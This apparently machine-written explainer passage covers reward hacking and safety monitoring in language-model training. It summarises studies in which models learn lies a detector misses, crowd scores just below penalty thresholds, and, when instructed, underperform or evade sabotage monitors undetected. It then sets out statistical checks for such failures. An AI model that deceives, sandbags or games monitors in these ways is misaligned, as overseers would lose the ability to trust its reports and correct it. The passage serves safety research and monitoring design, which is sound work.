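The biography results were more uneven. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1. Correctness is the share of factual claims that a checker could confirm from a Wikipedia extract.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
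| With the loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Original probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Neither original monitor had any effect on hallucination (invented detail). The improved judge almost eliminated exploits, cutting their share of biographies by 86.2 percentage points. A biography counts as an exploit if its detail score is above 0.70 and its correctness score is below 0.20, so a model can avoid exploits and still be inaccurate. Correctness reached 0.32 with the improved judge, compared with 0.49 for models trained without the loophole.

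The improved probe reduced exploits by only 9 points. Its recall was 68% on stored examples but only about 30% on the exploits that appeared as the behaviour became established during training. Dropping flagged answers and using easier prompts made this probe slightly less effective, so not all the lessons from the coding task applied here.

These improvements relied on knowing the loophole. Wong and colleagues used examples of the behaviour to choose the thresholds for both tasks, and a developer facing an unknown loophole would have no such examples. They also trained only one small model, without written reasoning. They say that no method fully prevented reward hacking without reducing performance, though the improved judge in medical chat seems to have come very close.

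### A lie detector in preference training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a less direct way of training against a monitor, in which a lie detector affects only the labels that people give to pairs of answers.

One study built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information given to the model. Its setup assumes a developer with two groups of labellers. Cheap labellers prefer the deceptive answer because they don't recognise the lie, while expensive labellers recognise it. A detector, which is a probe trained on a small part of the data, determines which answers the expensive labellers check.

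Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with a fixed rule that gave a truthful answer 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these labellers would prefer an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time and a detected lie about 12% of the time. Cundy and Gleave give 5% for detected lies, but that would correspond to a gap of 3 points, not 2.

If a detector has recall $R$ and the model can't tell which lies the detector will miss, a lie is worth $2 - 3R$ on average, so the truth is worth more whenever recall is above one-third. The recall needed in the experiments was much higher.

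| Algorithm | Recall during labelling | Average value of a lie | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

The original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave deceptive answers 22% of the time, so the first and third models became more honest. At a recall of 57%, the average lie received a much lower reward than the truth, but GRPO still produced a model that almost always lied. The model had learned to tell the kind of lies that the detector missed. In general, GRPO led to deception rates above 85% when recall was below roughly 70%, and to mostly honest models when recall was above 90%.

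The choice of algorithm made a large difference to the deception rate. DPO kept it below 25% at realistic levels of recall, and it rose gradually as recall fell. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. In GRPO, the model writes its own answers and a reward model scores them, so training can find and reinforce lies that score well. DPO trains on only one truthful and one deceptive answer per prompt, which provides little information about which lies escape detection.

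A more accurate reward model made the model trained with GRPO more deceptive. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model directly on the point values so that it could better predict which lies the detector would miss. With this reward model, GRPO produced an honest model only when the detector's recall was above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the standard reward model. More accurate reward models usually improve training, but here the reward itself favoured undetected lies.

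The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was weak. When the detector's recall was about 68% and the KL weight was below 0.05, around 90% of answers were undetected lies. Deception fell towards zero as the weight rose. When recall was about 91%, the weight made much less difference. The KL penalty helped here because the reference model was mostly honest. Wong and colleagues used a KL weight of only 0.001, which may help explain why their models evaded monitors so often, but the weights can't be compared directly because the reward scales differ.

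*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* suggests that a KL penalty can limit reward hacking without restricting the answers. The paper applies the penalty only to the model's predictions for the words of the prompt. On three tasks, this kept reward hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training.

False positives had little effect on training in Cundy and Gleave's main experiments, because an expensive labeller reviewed every flagged answer and cleared the truthful ones. They also tried a cheaper version that gave every flagged answer −1 without review. Early results were similar at moderate recall, but deception rose again when recall was between 90% and 100% and false positives were common. This complicates Wong and colleagues' advice to accept many false positives in return for high recall. The advice may work when the developer drops flagged answers or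 the penalty on acceptable ones is tolerable, but in this version the model seems to have learned more about the detector from penalties on truthful answers.

The lie detector was easier to trust than the probes in the coding task because Cundy and Gleave always applied it to the original model's activations. Training could therefore change what the model wrote but not how the detector scored a given text. Even so, evasion was common with GRPO. In the model that lied 93% of the time, many lies scored just below the threshold, well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but produced more false positives.

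Cundy and Gleave recommend detector recall above 90%, algorithms with little exploration, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model and a separate monitor to check for evasion. The exact thresholds come from one dataset, with as few as two runs per setting, and would probably differ elsewhere. Tests on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. Larger models had slightly more accurate detectors, but Cundy and Gleave expect these models to need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected, so a recall that keeps a small model honest may be too low for a large one.

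## Detecting violations that the penalty missed

Wong and colleagues could count exploits because they had built the loopholes themselves. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model usually has only scores, and the score used in training is a poor way to detect violations. Training lowers that score over thousands of steps, and may do so partly by favouring harmful answers that the scorer rates as less harmful than they are.

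### How proxy and true reward come apart

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same problem for reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because enough human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, then optimised language models against the proxies.

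The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let $z$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When a proxy picked the best of $n$ finished answers, the gold score followed

$$R = z\,(\alpha - \beta z)$$

and under reinforcement learning it followed $z(\alpha - \beta\log z)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the first formula peaks at 1.25 when $z = 2.5$, and the whole gain is gone by $z = 5$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

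Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the damage. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mostly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from, because simple random error can't explain it. If the proxy equaled the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, true reward would rise only half as much as the proxy, as in the optimizer's curse, but it would never decline. With a harm score, measured harm would keep falling after true harm had started to rise.

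Experiments in 2026 found similar declines with other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model earned reward for meeting the criteria in a medical rubric. Its gold score on a different medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a faster decline in a model trained on legal reasoning.

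| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

These accuracies come from only 84 held-out questions. A comparison on 320 held-out questions is more convincing. Over training, 141 of those answers changed from right to wrong, and 4 changed from wrong to right. The correlation between proxy and true reward stayed near zero during training, so the proxy gave almost no information about correctness.

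*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that the reward and KL curves developers normally watch give no sign of such a decline. The legal model is consistent with this, since its reward was rising and its KL divergence was still tiny when its accuracy fell.

Researchers disagree about whether a decline has to happen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls it inevitable under aggressive optimisation, whereas *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats it as a possibility to measure. The more cautious wording seems right because the outcome depends on the kind of error, which a developer rarely knows in advance.

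More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 increases the gain by only about 29%. They reweighted or selected finished answers instead of training a language model, and used no human labels.

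### Stopping where the proxy stops working

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) set a limit at the score where true quality peaks and starts to fall. They call this score the proxy point. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for matching the wording of a reference reply and another for matching its intent.

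In the best version, training kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while a multiplier held each reward at its proxy point. The multipliers could become negative, so training pushed a reward back down if it rose above that point. Setting the limits 10% higher or lower gave worse results. The two rewards were correlated, and the best pair of limits differed from the proxy points found for each reward alone.

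For harm, this would mean setting a lower limit on the measured cost. If human labels show that true harm stops falling once the average cost reaches −3, there is no reason to let training push it down to −6.

Finding the proxy points is difficult because it requires true scores. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten training runs to find them, or a single run of twice the length with regular checks, and they acknowledge that every version needs some access to the true objective. Their true score was an average of other automatic text measures, so they didn't test the method against human ratings in this work. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method with a learned reward model, repeated the search several times and kept the most conservative proxy point.

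### Fresh human labels

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of the trained model's answers. If a share $p$ of all answers are violations, the chance that $n$ random answers contain none is $(1-p)^n$. This is 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so a developer who finds no violation can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$. A clean sample of 3,000 still allows a rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 violations in every million answers. Getting the bound down to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean labels.

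The bound covers only violations that the labellers recognise. If they recognise half, finding no violations in 3,000 outputs is still consistent with a true rate of 0.2%. A developer who retrains the model also has to repeat the labelling.

### Correcting a flag rate

A classifier can check far more answers than people can, but the share it flags is not the violation rate. If it flags a share $q$ of all answers, with recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, the true rate is

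$$p = \frac{q - F}{R - F}$$

Suppose a classifier passes 97% of safe answers, so $F = 0.03$, and flags 4% of all answers. With a recall of 0.55, the figure Meta measured for Llama 2's threshold, the true violation rate is $0.01/0.52$, or 1.9%. If training has cut recall to 0.20 and the classifier still flags 4%, the true rate is $0.01/0.17$, or 5.9%.

| Out of 10,000 answers | Recall 0.55 | Recall 0.20 |
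|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 400 |
| True violations | 192 | 588 |
| Violations among the 400 flagged | 106 | 118 |
| Violations among the 9,600 unflagged | 86 | 470 |

A random sample of 500 unflagged answers would contain four or five violations at the higher recall and about 24 at the lower. Reviewing the flagged answers would hardly reveal the difference, because 26% of them are violations in one case and 29% in the other.

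Developers therefore need to measure recall again after training, using violations by the newly trained model. A classifier that reads only text gives the old test examples the same scores as before, so its recall on them can't change.

The false positive rate matters just as much when violations are rare. At a recall of 0.55, a false positive rate of 2% instead of 3% would double the estimate to 3.8%, and 4% would reduce it to zero. Training can change this rate too, as it did for the coding-task probe that initially flagged 60% of answers by mistake.

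### A second classifier

A second classifier can find some violations that the training scorer misses, particularly if it was trained on different data and from a different base model. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the training scorer's flags by 80% but the second classifier's by only 30%. Human reviewers should look first at the answers that only the second classifier flags. These answers may be violations that the training scorer missed, or the second classifier may be stricter.

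Wong and colleagues found that judges share many of their errors, so agreement between the two classifiers is weaker evidence. The second classifier's flag rate needs the same correction, with its recall and false positives measured on the new model's answers.

### Percentiles and the multiplier

High percentiles of the harm score can reveal bad answers that barely change the average. Estimating them takes fairly large samples, since only about ten of 1,000 scores lie above the 99th percentile. As a quick check, the highest of 299 random scores is above the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 299 fall below it is $0.99^{299}$, or about 0.05.

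Like the average, percentiles can't reveal harm that the scorer doesn't register.

The multiplier's values over the course of training are an easier clue to obtain, since the training software already records them. In the earlier chemical example, the multiplier was 1 when the model settled at the limit of 0.25. Suppose the model then learns the style of answer for which the cost model registers only 40% of the harm.

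| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Measured harm | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Helpfulness | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Multiplier | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| True harm | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Measured harm stays at the limit, so plotting it against training time shows no problem. But the multiplier falls by a third while helpfulness rises, which means that the limit has become easier to meet. Both changes would also occur if the model had found a style that really was only 40% as harmful. A sudden fall in the multiplier is therefore a good reason to have people read recent answers, but it isn't evidence of a violation by itself. A fixed penalty weight can't provide this signal because it doesn't change during training.

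### Crowding just below the threshold

If training penalises every answer that scores above a threshold, a model can avoid the penalty by producing answers that score just below the threshold. A developer can look for this by counting the answers on either side of the threshold before and after training, using the same prompts. The counts below are invented and use a threshold of 0.50.

| Harm score | Before training | After, general improvement | After, crowding |
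|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 120 | 55 | 150 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 100 | 40 | 20 |

A general improvement reduces the number of scores in all three bands. Crowding increases the number just below the threshold and reduces the number in the bands on either side. Before training, 55% of the scores between 0.40 and 0.60 were below the threshold, compared with 88% after crowding. That difference is about eight standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

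This test has to use the scorer from training, because the crowding appears on that scorer's scale. Cundy and Gleave saw similar crowding in their most deceptive model, where many lies scored just below the lie detector's threshold. They looked only at scores after training, whereas the full test also needs the counts from before training.

Crowding of scores just below the threshold shows that the model has responded to it, but the answers there may be acceptable, since the model could have lowered their scores by removing the last risky detail. Human labels for samples of answers in that range, taken before and after training, can show whether the share of harmful ones has grown.

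The test can also miss violations. If the scorer rates a harmful answer near zero, its score will be far from the threshold. Linear penalties and limits on average cost have no threshold for individual scores to cluster near.

### Red-teaming and failures in real use

Red-teamers search for violations that a random sample would rarely contain. A successful attack proves that a violation is possible but doesn't show how often users will see it. A failed search is hard to interpret because the result depends on how skilled and persistent the attackers were.

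OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, says the company repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new attacks with its latest automated red-teaming models. Repeating old attacks checks whether earlier fixes still hold. Since developers may have trained the model against those attacks, resisting them is weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

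Real use can also expose gaps in the tests. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who used a long-running model internally saw failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those incidents. It found that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. OpenAI also says that evaluations should match the mix and length of tasks in deployment. The $3/n$ bound above doesn't cover a task that runs for hours if it was calculated from short test questions.

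### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this text may contain things, such as an intention to misbehave, that training rewards the model for leaving out of its answers. If training doesn't score the reasoning, a monitor that reads it has independent evidence.

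OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommends that automated graders not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach models to evade monitoring.

This separation can fail by accident, as it did in some of OpenAI's earlier training runs, where graders that influenced the reward saw the reasoning. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence on whether this had made the models harder to monitor and mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

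Keeping the reasoning out of the reward doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. OpenAI's earlier study *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. But OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes escaped detection on sabotage tasks.

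OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests with such instructions, and that Astra broke fewer safety and security restrictions than Sol in its alignment evaluations. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

Astra may well be better behaved, but the halved flags are good evidence of that only if the monitor's recall was similar for both models, and the overview gives no recall for either in this test. Human review of unflagged tasks from both models would be stronger evidence. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

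### Monitoring live traffic

OpenAI now also checks some of what its monitors pass, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, which describes a system the company set out in October 2026. Probes screen the traffic, with thresholds set to raise recall despite many false alarms. An AI reviewer then examines everything the probes flag and a random 5% of what they pass. Frontier training runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

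The 5% sample is a check on the unflagged answers, where the missed incidents were in the earlier example. It works much better for common failures than for rare ones. If the probes miss 100 incidents, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one, but the chance falls to 40% if they miss 10 and 5% if they miss one. The reviewer also has to recognise the incident, which is less likely if the reviewer makes the same errors as the probes.

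In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring on this scale added 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company now evaluates how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before deployment. If those evaluations measure recall on the new model's own violations, OpenAI has the figure it needs to interpret the flags raised on that model.

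### The cost of reserving a monitor

To keep a monitor as an independent check, a developer can't use it to train the model, which can mean giving up a real improvement. In the medical chat task, the improved judge cut sycophancy by 23 percentage points when its flags affected the reward. If it had been used only as a monitor, it would have measured the sycophancy without reducing it.

A reserved monitor can also lose its independence even if it is never part of the reward. The optimizer's curse applies if a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags. The same problem develops more slowly if the developer keeps changing the training data until the flags disappear. After an alarm, it is safer to look for the cause, such as a loophole in one task, and fix that. The developer can then use fresh human labels to check whether the fix worked, rather than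 relying on the monitor for every attempt.

A developer may lose much less by reserving human labels for testing than by reserving a monitor. Suppose a developer holds back a fifth of 100,000 comparisons. If the gain from $M$ comparisons is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, as in the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the best achievable gain falls by only about 1%. That estimate comes from general preference data. Examples of rare, severe harm are scarcer. If a developer has only 50 of them, holding back ten may make the cost model noticeably worse and still give only a rough estimate of its recall.
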